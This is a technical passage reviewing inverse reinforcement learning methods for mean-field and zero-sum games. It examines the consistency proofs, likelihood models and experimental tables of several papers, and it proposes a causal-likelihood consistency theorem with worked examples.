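The virus and left-right demonstrations came from social optima, and the others from Nash equilibria. Each method received one to ten plays of the game, and the researchers repeated every test ten times.

The researchers computed the social optimum under the learned reward and under the true one, then compared the resulting policies, population distributions and returns. None of the measures compares the two rewards directly. Policy deviation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, summed over states and times.

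With the environment unchanged, the margin method came close to the expert on the three non-cooperative games, and the population-level method deviated more. On the cooperative games both did well, but the margin method needed fewer plays. The researchers then changed the transition probabilities, for instance by making 20% of moves random in the left-right game, and recomputed the social optima with rewards learned from ten plays:

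| Game | Policy deviation, margin | Policy deviation, population-level | Return, expert | Return, margin | Return, population-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.305 | 1.130 | −35.05 | −35.54 | −35.92 |
| Malware | 0.411 | 1.466 | −18.06 | −18.52 | −19.15 |
| Virus (cooperative) | 1.544 | 1.892 | −1.17 | −1.61 | −1.55 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 7.089 | 7.550 | 94.27 | 93.58 | 93.21 |
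| Left-right (cooperative) | 0.683 | 0.734 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.55 |

The margin method has a much lower policy deviation in the investment and malware games, as we would expect if the population-level method is biased there. The gap in rock-paper-scissors is small compared with the reported spread across runs (0.54 and 0.84). In the two cooperative games, the population-level method has slightly higher returns.

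Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile with the games as described. In rock-paper-scissors, the population's average reward cannot exceed 1 per step, so no policy that everyone follows can return more than 50, yet the table lists the expert's return as 94.27. In the left-right game, the population loses at least 0.5 per step, or about 20 in total after discounting, but the expert's return is listed as −0.52. After rounding, the margin method's five policy deviations and their spreads also match those the 2021 paper reports for a different method, on noisy demonstrations and with unchanged transition probabilities. At least one of the two tables is probably mislabelled.

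The choice of measure causes a separate problem in the investment game. Nash demonstrations contain no information about the weight on average quality, but the social optimum depends on it. Under the true reward, raising every firm's quality by one level gains each firm 0.03 per step and costs it 0.2, so the population does best if nobody invests. A learned reward that left out average quality would explain the demonstrations equally well, but its social optimum would have firms investing early in the game, so the demonstrations alone cannot account for a low policy deviation here.

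### Battle games

The second set of experiments used a simulated battle between two groups of 64 agents on a grid. An agent received 5 for killing an opponent and 0.2 for attacking one, and lost 1 when an opponent attacked or killed it. It also received small penalties for moving and for attacking empty squares. To make the reward depend on the population, Chen and colleagues subtracted 0.1 times the agent's average distance from its own side whenever it attacked an opponent. In a cooperative version, each agent instead received its group's average reward.

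The measures were again policy deviation, population deviation and return. The margin method matched the experts more closely in the mixed version and needed fewer plays in both versions. The experts learned with a multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm that does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, so the demonstrations may not satisfy the theorem's main assumption.

Lambrecht and Laurière tested parameter recovery directly in three simulated games with random shocks common to all agents. Their Bayesian method recovered the true parameters accurately from few observations and outperformed an adaptation of the margin method.

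## The likelihood theorem for mean-field games

The margin method assumes that agents never make mistakes. Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed a companion method for agents who do. It assumes a noisy equilibrium and estimates the reward as the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. Likelihood is a natural starting point for a consistency proof because the expected log-likelihood is highest at the true reward if the model of behaviour is correct.

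### Two replacements

Let π^ω and μ^ω be the policy and population distribution in the noisy equilibrium for a candidate parameter ω, with the temperature set to 1. An agent then produces the trajectory τ with probability

p_ω(τ) = μ₀(s₀) Πₜ πₜ^ω(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, μₜ^ω).

No formula gives μ^ω in terms of ω, so the observer would have to solve a game for every candidate reward. Chen and colleagues avoid this with two replacements.

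They first replace the action probabilities with the exponential of the total reward R_ω(τ) along the trajectory:

q_ω(τ) = μ₀(s₀) Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, μₜ^ω) · exp(R_ω(τ)) / Z_ω,

where Z_ω is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories. This trajectory model comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who used it to learn the route preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from 100,000 miles of GPS data. In their road network, every turn leads to a known road. For random transitions they offered the formula only as an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

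The other replacement uses the observed distribution μ̂ in place of μ^ω, and it does little harm. Chen and colleagues describe the result as the likelihood of a misspecified model, since it treats the policy and the population as independent. But as in the margin method, the population condition already holds for the observed behaviour, so a candidate reward only has to reproduce the observed policy against the true population. In the two-road example, holding the share at p̂ gives the same line of estimates as solving the equilibrium for each candidate.

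Fixing the population at μ̂ also makes estimation easier, because it reduces the mean-field game to a single-agent problem. By contrast, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, tried to learn the rewards and policies of several agents at once in a pursuit game. The joint problem was not convex, so they updated one agent at a time and accepted solutions that might not be optimal.

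Letting the population vary freely during the fit also has drawbacks. In *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) consider doing so in a related method and point out that the solution may then have a different population from the observed one and may not be an equilibrium.

### What Theorem 4 claims

Theorem 4 assumes that the demonstrations are independent and come from the unique noisy equilibrium of an unknown reward in the family, and that the reward is differentiable in ω. It states that, with probability one as M → ∞, the derivative of the simplified log-likelihood has a root that maximises the expected log-likelihood of the trajectory model.

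The appendix writes this derivative as

Σ_τ [p̂(τ) − exp(R_ω(τ))/Ẑ_ω] ∂R_ω(τ)/∂ω,

where p̂(τ) is the fraction of demonstrations that follow τ, and Ẑ_ω is the simplified normalising sum. As M grows, p̂ converges to the true distribution of trajectories and μ̂ converges to μ. The proof then sets ω to a maximiser of the likelihood and says that both terms in the bracket equal the probability of τ, so the derivative is zero.

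This last step assumes that the trajectory model can match the data exactly. If it can, the true reward maximises the likelihood, but so does any other reward that produces the same behaviour. At temperature 1, for example, the pairs b = 1.25, c = 1 and b = 2.85, c = 5 both put 70% of drivers on road A, so both maximise the likelihood. The word "unique" in the theorem means that each reward has only one equilibrium, so it does not rule out several rewards sharing the same equilibrium.

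Once μ̂ is fixed, estimation does not need that kind of uniqueness, because the observer never computes μ^ω and a given population has only one noisy best response. The game can have several equilibria as long as all the demonstrations come from the same one. The demonstrations must also come from agents with the same reward, an assumption that *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* relaxes in a method for agents with different, unknown objectives.

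The theorem gives the true parameter only if the reward is identified and the trajectory model is correct. Earlier sections discussed identification. The trajectory model has two faults, one in how the paper defines the normalising sum and one in how it treats chance.

### The normalising sum

The paper defines Ẑ_ω as the sum of exp(R_ω(τ)) over the demonstrations, not over all possible trajectories. The appendix does the same. If Rⱼ is the total reward of demonstration j, the objective is then

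(1/M) Σⱼ Rⱼ − log Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ).

The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so this objective can never exceed −log M. It reaches −log M exactly when every demonstration has the same total reward. The zero reward satisfies this condition for every data set, so it is always a maximiser if the class contains it. In that case, the true reward is a maximiser only if all the recorded agents earned the same total reward.

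In the two-road example, drivers on A and B earn the same when b = c(2p̂ − 1). That is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, but the drivers are playing a noisy equilibrium. If the true b is 1.25 and the city knows that c = 1, its estimate of b tends to 0.4. The noisy equilibrium for that estimate has 57% of drivers on road A instead of the observed 70%.

A more generous reading is that the sum counts each distinct trajectory once. With enough data it would then cover every possible trajectory, and the estimate in the two-road example would be correct. But the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the game. The left-right game, one of the test tasks, has about 2 × 10¹⁵ of them over 50 steps. Almost all of 100 demonstrations from noisy agents will be different, so the sum over distinct trajectories will again be nearly the same as the sum over demonstrations.

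Chen and colleagues also leave the transition probabilities out of the simplified sum because, with μ̂ fixed, these probabilities do not depend on ω. This justifies dropping them from the logarithm of the numerator, where they only add a constant. But inside the sum they weight the trajectories, so removing them changes where the maximum lies.

These errors are easy to fix. The sum should run over all possible trajectories and include the transition probabilities. Even then, the trajectory model is wrong if the environment is random.

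### Agents who cannot foresee chance

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives +2 or −2 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 0, so at temperature 1 the agent gambles half the time.

The trajectory model instead assigns weights to the three possible trajectories. The safe one has weight e⁰ = 1. The winning and losing gambles have weights ½e² and ½e⁻², which add up to 3.76. The model therefore predicts that the agent gambles with probability 3.76/4.76, or 0.79. It also predicts that 98% of gamblers win, which no policy could bring about.

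Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to how the model values an uncertain outcome. An agent should average the value V of the possible next states, but the trajectory model uses log E[exp(V)], which the best outcome dominates. For the gamble, this gives 1.33 instead of 0. The agent therefore seeks risk, and a small chance of a high reward can outweigh a likely disaster.

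Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe the same error in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under the trajectory model, an agent can obtain an outcome of probability ½ whenever it likes, at a penalty of log 2. In their example, a shortcut leads with equal probability to the goal, worth 1, or to a state worth −100. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the model can favour the shortcut over a slower path that always reaches the goal.

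An observer who fits this model to real choices will get the rewards wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the observer knows the gamble's payoffs and estimates the safe action's payoff, x, which is actually 0. Since the model overvalues the gamble, the observer must overestimate x to explain why half the agents play safe.

| Model fitted | Predicted share gambling at x = 0 | Limit of the estimate of x |
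|---|---|---|
| Agent's actual choice probabilities | 50% | 0 |
| Trajectory model | 79% | 1.33 |
| Trajectory model without transition probabilities | 88% | 2.02 |

More demonstrations do not reduce these errors. The estimates also do not reproduce the behaviour they came from, because agents who received 1.33 for playing safe would gamble only 21% of the time.

If the observer instead knows that x = 0 and estimates the size of the stake, the trajectory likelihood is highest at a stake of zero. The choices contain no information about the stake, since a fair gamble is worth 0 on average whatever its size. A correct likelihood would be flat, and the observer would at least see that the data cannot determine the stake.

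The error is small when little depends on chance. With a gamble of ±0.2, the trajectory model predicts 50.5% gambling. But chance matters a good deal in some of the games Chen and colleagues test. In the investment game, a firm that invests at the first step from quality 0 may gain from zero to nine levels. Each level is worth 0.03 per step, so over the other 49 steps the outcome can change the firm's total reward by about 13.

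Random starting states cause a similar error even if every transition is deterministic. Suppose half the agents start in a state that gives them 2 more units of reward, whatever they do. The trajectory model predicts that 88% of agents start there. Since only half the demonstrations do, fitting the model pushes the estimated bonus towards zero. Gleave and Toyer prove that the trajectory formula is exact when both the transitions and the starting state are deterministic. All five test games have random starting states, and three of them (investment, malware and virus) also have random transitions.

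### Why the closest distribution is not enough

Chen and colleagues justify the trajectory model with another result, Theorem 3. It is supposed to establish that, among all pairs of a policy and a population distribution that satisfy the population condition, the noisy equilibrium minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agents' actual distribution of trajectories to the trajectory model.

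The proof of Theorem 4 needs the distribution of the agent's behaviour to equal the trajectory model, but even the smallest possible divergence between them may be far from zero. In the gamble, the agent's real behaviour has a divergence of 0.87 from the trajectory model, and no other policy has a lower one.

Theorem 3 is also false as stated. Its proof holds the population at its equilibrium distribution and varies only the policy, which is a different problem from varying both together. Suppose the stake of the gamble is four times the share of agents who gamble. Each agent takes the stake as given and still faces a fair gamble, so in the noisy equilibrium half of them gamble and the stake is 2. But the divergence is smallest when only 19% gamble, because a lower share reduces both the stake and the model's error about chance. The result is correct if the population is held fixed.

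### The causal likelihood

The remedy is to model each action using only what the agent knows when it acts. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) developed this approach and called it maximum causal entropy. They started from the premise that future states do not causally influence earlier actions, so a model of an action should not depend on later random outcomes.

For a mean-field game with μ̂ fixed, the calculation starts at the last step, with no value beyond it, and works backwards:

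Qₜ(s, a) = r_ω(s, a, μ̂ₜ) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a, μ̂ₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′),

Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s, a)).

The policy is πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)), which is the logit formula at temperature 1. The observer then maximises the average over demonstrations of

Σₜ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ).

The exponential applies to the agent's choices, while the next state enters through an ordinary average, so the gamble is worth 0. The starting state and the transitions contribute only terms that do not depend on ω. Gleave and Toyer show that, for a reward linear in known features, maximising the expected log-likelihood of this form is equivalent to finding the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrators' average features.

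This likelihood is p_ω(τ), the first formula in this section, with μ̂ in place of μ^ω. Chen and colleagues had therefore written down the right likelihood before they replaced the action probabilities with exponentiated rewards. They did not need that replacement to make the problem tractable, because once the population is fixed, backward induction gives the action probabilities directly, with about as much computation as finding the best response in the margin method. If the transitions are unknown, the observer must estimate them or use a simulator.

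Levine reaches the same recursion from the trajectory model. He looks for the policy whose trajectories are closest to the model while keeping the transition probabilities fixed, so the agent cannot choose the outcomes of random transitions. The proof of Theorem 3 does the same when it holds the population fixed, and it produces the correct policy. The mistake comes afterwards, in fitting the reward to the trajectory model instead of to that policy.

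Later methods for mean-field games apply causal entropy to demonstrations from a Nash equilibrium. Anahtarci and colleagues choose the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the observed population and average features. They study infinite-horizon games and note that the distribution over whole trajectories is not well defined in this setting. Alkır and colleagues extend the approach to long-run average rewards and say that they recover a policy instead of estimating the reward directly. For their more flexible class of rewards, they recover the policy by maximising a log-likelihood.

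In the two-road example, with 70% of drivers on road A, this approach recovers the correct policy. But the reward it recovers gives A an advantage of 0.85 instead of zero, because the approach treats the split as the result of noise.

### What the algorithm does instead

In practice, Chen and colleagues don't maximise the simplified likelihood either. Their algorithm, MF-AIRL, trains a classifier against artificial agents, much as Yu and colleagues did for games with a few agents. It trains these agents backwards from the last step to maximise their expected reward plus entropy under the real transition probabilities, so they don't act as if they could choose how random transitions turn out.

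The reward can still go wrong. The classifier scores each move with

f = r(s, a, μ) + g(s′, μ′) − g(s, μ),

where g is a learned potential that is meant to absorb the effects of shaping, and s′ and μ′ are the next state and population. When the artificial agents match the demonstrators, the best classifier has f = log π(a | s). If each action leads to one known state, the true reward satisfies this equation with g equal to the value function V.

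In the gamble, the true reward is not a solution. To fit the true rewards in the final states, g must be 4 higher after a win than after a loss. But log π(a | s) for the decision to gamble is the same in both cases, which requires g to be the same after a win as after a loss. Gleave and Toyer warn more generally that many of the key results for this kind of algorithm hold only in deterministic environments.

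Theorem 4 does not cover the classifier or the neural network that represents the reward, so the experiments test a method that nobody has proved consistent.

### Experiments with noisy demonstrations

Chen and colleagues used the same five games as in their work on the margin method, again with 50 time steps. This time they knew the rewards and transition probabilities and computed the noisy equilibrium numerically, so the demonstrations came from the equilibrium that the theory assumes. They compared MF-AIRL with the margin method and Yang and colleagues' population-level method.

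To score a learned reward, they held the population at the true equilibrium and computed the noisy best response under the learned reward. They then measured this policy's distance from the expert's and its return under the true reward. When the transitions were unchanged, MF-AIRL's policy was the closest to the expert's in all five games, and it improved fastest as the number of demonstrations grew.

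In the next test, they learned rewards from 100 trajectories, changed the transition probabilities, and computed a new equilibrium under the true reward. A lower policy deviation is better.

| Game | Deviation, MF-AIRL | Deviation, margin | Deviation, population-level | Return, expert | Return, MF-AIRL | Return, margin | Return, population-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.06 | −35.87 | −35.19 | −35.92 | −37.73 |
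| Malware | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.54 | −18.90 | −18.49 | −18.82 | −19.59 |
| Virus | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.76 | −1.24 | −1.71 | −2.16 | −2.66 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.11 | 6.56 | 6.47 | 93.16 | 93.36 | 91.28 | 91.99 |
| Left-right | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 | −0.64 | −1.70 | −1.93 | −2.67 |

MF-AIRL has the lowest deviation in every game, though its lead is large in the investment game and small in the last three. It sometimes earns more than the expert, which is possible because a noisy expert gives up some return for entropy. The margin method matches the expert's return more closely than MF-AIRL does in the investment and malware games.

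Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about rewards. MF-AIRL includes a potential term to deal with shaping and the other methods do not, so its advantage may come partly from that term. The researchers also supplied the new population distribution when they computed each best response, so the test does not show whether the learned rewards could have been used to predict how the population would change.

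In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the entropy weight, which is the demonstrators' temperature. They reasoned that strong noise makes the task too easy because agents then choose almost uniformly. They used 100 trajectories at a weight of 0, which is Nash play, and another 100 at 0.1. The table gives the policy deviations.

| Game | Weight 0, MF-AIRL | Weight 0, margin | Weight 0.1, MF-AIRL | Weight 0.1, margin |
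|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Virus | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 9.71 | 9.36 | 7.09 | 8.40 |
| Left-right | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Each method does better on the kind of demonstrations it assumes. The margin method is slightly ahead in all five games under Nash play, and MF-AIRL is ahead in all five when play is slightly noisy. The differences are often small, but they are in the direction the theory suggests.

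The returns are less trustworthy. As in the 2022 experiments, the returns for rock-paper-scissors and the left-right game are impossible for the games as described. MF-AIRL's returns at weight 0 in the investment, malware and rock-paper-scissors games (−35.92, −19.15 and 93.21) are also identical to those the 2022 paper lists for the population-level method after a change in transitions. Like the matching policy deviations, this suggests that at least one of the two papers has mislabelled its results.

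Chen and colleagues conclude that MF-AIRL can recover the true reward. However, they compare policies and returns, and when the transitions are unchanged, many different rewards would score equally well. Even a perfect score would not determine the scale of the reward at weight 0.1, where a method that assumes temperature 1 should learn rewards ten times too large.

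## Estimators that converge when the reward is identified

None of the theorems examined so far, for games with a few agents or for mean-field games, proves that the estimate converges to the true reward. A complete proof is possible in noisy zero-sum games for the two-step method of Liao and colleagues, which estimates the equilibrium first and then the reward. The same two steps also work in mean-field games, with a likelihood in place of the equations.

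### Frequencies, then least squares

As before, the equilibrium equations of a noisy zero-sum game are Xθ = τy, where X contains averaged feature differences, y signed log-ratios of action probabilities and θ the d reward weights. The observer puts the observed action frequencies into X and y, which gives X̂ and ŷ. Sampling noise usually leaves these equations without an exact solution, so the observer picks the θ that minimises ‖X̂θ − τŷ‖². If X̂ has rank d, the answer is

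θ̂ = τ(X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹X̂ᵀŷ.

The proof that θ̂ converges to the true weights θ∗ has four steps.

1. By the law of large numbers, the frequencies converge almost surely to the equilibrium probabilities.
2. X̂ therefore converges to X, because its entries are weighted averages with the frequencies as weights. ŷ converges to y because the logarithm is continuous at positive numbers, and in a noisy equilibrium every action has positive probability.
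3. Let σ be the smallest singular value of X, which is positive when X has rank d. By Weyl's inequality, replacing X by X̂ changes each singular value by at most ‖X̂ − X‖, the largest singular value of the difference. Once this is below σ/2, the smallest singular value of X̂ is above σ/2, so X̂ also has rank d.
4. Since Xθ∗ = τy, the error is exactly

   θ̂ − θ∗ = (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹X̂ᵀ[τ(ŷ − y) − (X̂ − X)θ∗],

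   and its length is at most (2/σ)(τ‖ŷ − y‖ + ‖X̂ − X‖‖θ∗‖), which tends to zero.

The standard consistency theorem requires a compact parameter set, but this estimator doesn't need one because the formula gives the estimate directly. The noise in X̂ shrinks as the data grow, so the bias it causes disappears, unlike in ordinary regression, where noise in the explanatory variables biases the coefficients however large the sample.

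Liao and colleagues use a longer argument that bounds the errors in X̂ᵀX̂ and X̂ᵀŷ separately. At one point they divide by a quantity built from the smallest singular values of each player's block of equations, which can be zero even when X has full rank, for example if each player has fewer equations than there are weights. Using the smallest singular value σ of the whole matrix X fixes this.

The size of σ strongly affects how much data the observer needs. In the asymmetric version of matching pennies, where the row player wins twice the stake when both show heads, σ is 0.45 at a stake of 1 and 0.06 at a stake of 10. After a million plays, the standard error of the estimated stake is 0.7% of its true value at a stake of 1 and 4.3% at a stake of 10. To reach the same percentage error, the observer needs about 35 times as many plays at the higher stake.

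### The error bound

Theorem 2.3 of Liao and colleagues turns errors in the frequencies into errors in the weights. It measures the frequency errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose this distance is at most ε₁/2 for the row player and ε₂/2 for the column player, and that ε₁ and ε₂ are smaller than the respective player's smallest action probability. With m and n actions, the squared error ‖θ̂ − θ∗‖² is then at most a constant times

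ε₁²(1 + m(1 + ε₂²)) + ε₂²(1 + n(1 + ε₁²)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the frequencies from M demonstrations satisfy these conditions on the distances with ε₁ = (√m + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√M and ε₂ given by the same expression with n in place of m. Substituting these values gives Theorem 2.4, which bounds the squared payoff error by a term of order (m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ))/M.

The constant depends on how rarely the players choose their least likely actions. In the appendix, the terms with m and n also contain 1/(μ_min − ε₁)² and 1/(ν_min − ε₂)², where μ_min and ν_min are the players' smallest action probabilities. The constant also depends on σ and on the features, and the step from weights to payoffs involves a sum over all mn entries of the payoff matrix that is not shown explicitly.

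By direct calculation, the variance of log μ̂(a) is about (1 − μ(a))/(Mμ(a)) for large M, so it is much higher for rare actions. With 10,000 demonstrations, the standard error is 0.01 for an action with probability 0.5 and 0.32 for one with probability 0.001. If all m actions are equally likely, the variances add up to m(m − 1)/M, in line with the m² in the published bound. A single action with probability 0.001 contributes about 1,000/M, which is about the total for 32 equally likely actions.

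The choice of reference action matters for the same reason. Every log-ratio for a player has the same denominator, so the large error from a rare reference action enters all of that player's equations. The observer should choose an action that the player takes often.

### Actions missing from the sample

If a player never takes some action in the sample, that action's frequency is zero. Its log-ratio is then minus infinity, or undefined if it is the reference action, so the least-squares estimate can't be computed.

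Theorem 2.4 does not account for this problem because it omits the condition on ε₁ and ε₂ that its proof uses from Theorem 2.3. As stated, the theorem applies to every M, including M = 1, where each player has taken only one action and the estimate cannot exist. The omitted condition can require many demonstrations. If the rarest of a player's four actions has probability 0.05, it requires about 8,900 at 95% confidence, although 59 are enough to see that action at least once with the same confidence.

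The estimator is still consistent, because with probability one every action eventually appears, and the estimate exists from then on. But the average error is not finite for any M, as with the plug-in estimate for two roads, so the guarantees hold with high probability rather than on average.

A simple remedy is to add 1/2 to every count before taking logarithms. The estimate remains consistent because the addition becomes negligible as the counts grow, but the log-ratio for an action missing from the data depends more on the added 1/2 than on the data. Another remedy is to fit a model of the policy by maximum likelihood. Liao and colleagues do this for Markov games with a logit formula whose weights have length at most 1 and whose features have length at most K, so every fitted probability is at least e^(−2K)/m.

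Neither remedy reveals the payoff of an action that has zero probability in an exact Nash equilibrium. The action's true log-ratio is infinite, and since the player never chooses it, we can infer only that its expected payoff is no higher than that of the actions the player chooses.

### Estimating the feasible set

When X has rank below d, the target is the feasible set Θ, which contains all weight vectors of length at most B that satisfy Xθ = τy. Liao and colleagues estimate it with the tolerance described earlier, keeping every θ of length at most B with

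‖X̂θ − τŷ‖² ≤ κ.

For any θ in Θ, the left side is at most 2B²‖X̂ − X‖² + 2τ²‖ŷ − y‖². Since κ is set to an upper bound on this quantity, the estimated set contains all of Θ.

Conversely, every θ in the estimated set satisfies the true equations up to an error of order √κ. Moving it to the nearest exact solution changes it by at most that error divided by the smallest non-zero singular value of X. That solution may be slightly longer than B, but a further move of the same order fixes this unless B exactly equals the length of the shortest solution. Apart from that case, the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is of order √κ.

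Theorem 2.7 sets κ in proportion to 1/M and concludes that the distance converges to zero in probability. With a fixed constant of proportionality, this is not quite right. In the earlier sample of 100 plays of matching pennies, with 52 heads from one player and 49 from the other, the left side of the inequality is about 0.008(1 + θ²) at temperature 1. The true feasible set contains every stake up to B, but a small κ excludes the larger ones. For large M, the probability that the estimated set contains all of Θ is about

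1 − exp(−Mκ/(8(1 + B²))).

With B = 10 and κ = 100/M, this probability is 12% however many plays the observer records, and when the set falls short, the missing part does not shrink with more plays. Convergence in probability requires Mκ to grow without limit, for example with κ proportional to (log M)/M. For a fixed confidence level, a large enough constant Mκ is sufficient, and 95% confidence requires κ = 2,420/M. The formula in the paper gives about 55,000/M, which is safe but much larger than necessary. The formula also uses the smallest action probabilities, which the observer has to estimate.

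Liao and colleagues also consider reporting only the shortest weight vector in the feasible set. If the rows of X are linearly independent, the estimate converges to this vector at rate 1/√M, but the vector need not give the true reward.

### Estimating the temperature too

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* adds one step to handle an unknown temperature. Least squares with τ set to 1 gives an estimate û of the ratio θ/τ. If the true weights have known length C, the estimates are

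τ̂ = C/‖û‖ and θ̂ = τ̂û.

Both are continuous functions of û away from zero, so they converge whenever û does. Theorem 4.6 shows that, for large enough M, both errors are at most a constant times √((m + n) log(1/δ)/M) with probability at least 1 − δ.

Again, some of the dependence on the game is in the constants. They contain another factor of √(m + n), so the bound grows in proportion to m + n rather than √(m + n). They also contain 1/σ and 1/ξ, where ξ is a lower bound on every action probability.

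This theorem does deal with missing actions. It requires M to be large enough that every action's observed frequency is within ξ/2 of its true probability, so no frequency can be zero. With ten actions per player, ξ is at most 0.1, so the proof's condition requires at least 8,500 demonstrations for 95% confidence.

When the rank condition fails, the paper constructs a set of pairs (θ, τ) using a tolerance like κ and an upper limit on the temperature. It proves that, with high probability, the set contains every feasible pair, but this result does not show that the set shrinks to the feasible pairs as M grows.

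### Markov games

Each demonstration in a Markov game is a complete play of the game. At each step, the observer applies least squares to the expected returns Q, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state to obtain the reward. Liao and colleagues estimate that value by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. For a game with |S| states, they prove that the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true feasible sets is of order |S|(m + n)/√M for large M, ignoring logarithms and the number of features.

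The theorem assumes that play reaches every state at every step with at least some fixed probability, because the observer estimates each state's policy separately. Even for a small game with four states, six steps and five actions per player, it requires at least 60,000 plays at δ = 0.05, and more if some states or actions are rare.

Fitting one policy model across all states means the demonstrations do not need to visit each state often. The guarantee then covers the average reward error, weighted by how often play reaches each state, so the estimate may be poor in rare states.

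### A consistency theorem for mean-field games

In a mean-field game, the observer can estimate the population distribution μ from the demonstrations and then maximise the causal likelihood of the recorded actions. For a candidate ω, backward induction gives the noisy best response πₜ(a | s; ω, μ̂) to the estimated population. The estimate ω̂ maximises

(1/M) Σⱼ Σₜ log πₜ(aₜʲ | sₜʲ; ω, μ̂)

over the allowed parameters Ω. Suppose that there are finitely many states, actions and time steps, and that the M demonstrations are independent trajectories from one noisy mean-field equilibrium with known temperature 1 and true parameter ω∗. Suppose also that

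1. Ω is compact and contains ω∗;
2. the reward is jointly continuous in ω and μ, and the transition probabilities are known and continuous at the true μ;
3. no other ω in Ω has the same noisy best response to the true μ in all the states that agents visit.

Then ω̂ converges to ω∗ almost surely.

The proof checks the four premises of the standard consistency theorem. Compactness is an assumption. The limit of the objective is the expected log-likelihood with μ known. At ω, it falls short of its value at ω∗ by

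Σₜ Σₛ μₜ(s) KL(πₜ(· | s) ‖ πₜ(· | s; ω, μ)),

where π is the equilibrium policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree, so by the third assumption ω∗ is the unique maximum.

Continuity follows by backward induction. At the last step, Q is the reward, which is continuous. At earlier steps, Q adds an average of V over the next states, and V is a continuous function of the later Q values. Since Ω is compact, a small error in μ̂ has a uniformly small effect on log π over Ω. Replacing μ by μ̂ therefore changes the objective by an amount that tends to zero uniformly.

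The remaining error is the ordinary sampling error with μ known. If rewards lie between −R and R and the game has T steps, then |log π| is at most 2RT + log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. The sampling error is at most this bound times the total absolute error in the observed frequencies of states and actions over all steps. This total tends to zero almost surely and does not depend on ω, so the convergence is uniform in ω.

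The objective is well defined even when some actions never appear in the demonstrations. It takes logarithms of the model's probabilities, which are all positive, and an action that nobody took adds nothing to the sum.

The observer can also replace the known transition probabilities with the observed frequencies of moves from each state and action at each time. Noisy agents eventually try every action in every state they can reach, so these frequencies converge where they matter. The proof then no longer requires transitions to be continuous in μ, so it covers cases such as an investment game whose average quality lies exactly at the threshold. Predicting behaviour under a different population would still require knowing how transitions depend on μ.

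### Standard errors in the two-road example

The two-road example with c = 1 and temperature 1 satisfies the theorem if b lies in a known bounded range. Different values of b give different choice probabilities at the true share, so b is identified. When the maximum is inside the range, the result is again the plug-in estimate

b̂ = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) + 2p̂ − 1.

Its standard error for large M is the standard error of p̂ times the derivative of this formula:

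√(p(1 − p)/M) · (1/(p(1 − p)) + 2).

At p = 0.7, this is 0.31 for 100 drivers and 0.031 for 10,000. The true b is 1.25, so the estimate is rough with 100 drivers and good with 10,000.

The 2 in the formula comes from estimating the population share. If the sample overstates the share on road A, the choices make A look more attractive and the congestion estimate makes it look more crowded. Both errors raise b̂. An observer who treats p̂ as the exact population share gets a standard error of 0.22 for 100 drivers instead of 0.31. The resulting 95% confidence interval would contain the true b only about 83% of the time.

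### Two-step estimation in econometrics

Economists have long used this approach for dynamic games between firms. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) studies firms that repeatedly make choices such as whether to enter or leave a market. Each firm has private information about its own costs or profits, so its rivals can predict its choices only as probabilities, as in a noisy equilibrium. The observer estimates these probabilities from data on many markets, computes each firm's best response to them, and chooses the payoff parameters that make the observed choices most likely. The rivals' estimated policies play the same role as μ̂ in the mean-field theorem.

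This two-step estimator is consistent, but in small samples the noise in the estimated probabilities can bias it. To reduce this bias, Aguirregabiria and Mira replace the estimated probabilities with the best responses at the fitted parameters, refit the parameters, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. Under their conditions, the resulting estimator is consistent and can be more precise than the two-step one.

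In the two-road example, repetition makes no difference because the fitted choice probability already equals the observed share. Repetition can help when the model has fewer parameters than there are observed frequencies, because the fitted model then smooths out some of the noise.

### Guarantees that assume known statistics

Recent maximum causal entropy methods for mean-field games use similar likelihoods, but their proofs assume that the population distribution and the demonstrators' average features are known, so their guarantees cover only the optimisation. Anahtarci and colleagues represent the reward with a kernel, which measures similarity between situations, so the reward in one situation is a weighted sum of its similarities to others. They prove that the gradient of their log-likelihood changes smoothly with the reward, and use this to show that gradient ascent converges. The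 "theoretical consistency of the algorithm" mentioned in their abstract refers to this convergence as the number of computing steps grows.

Anahtarci and colleagues also report that their reformulation of a constrained entropy problem as a log-likelihood problem cannot be used in games with a finite horizon and a changing population. The mean-field theorem above does not rely on that equivalence, because it starts from the likelihood of the actions.

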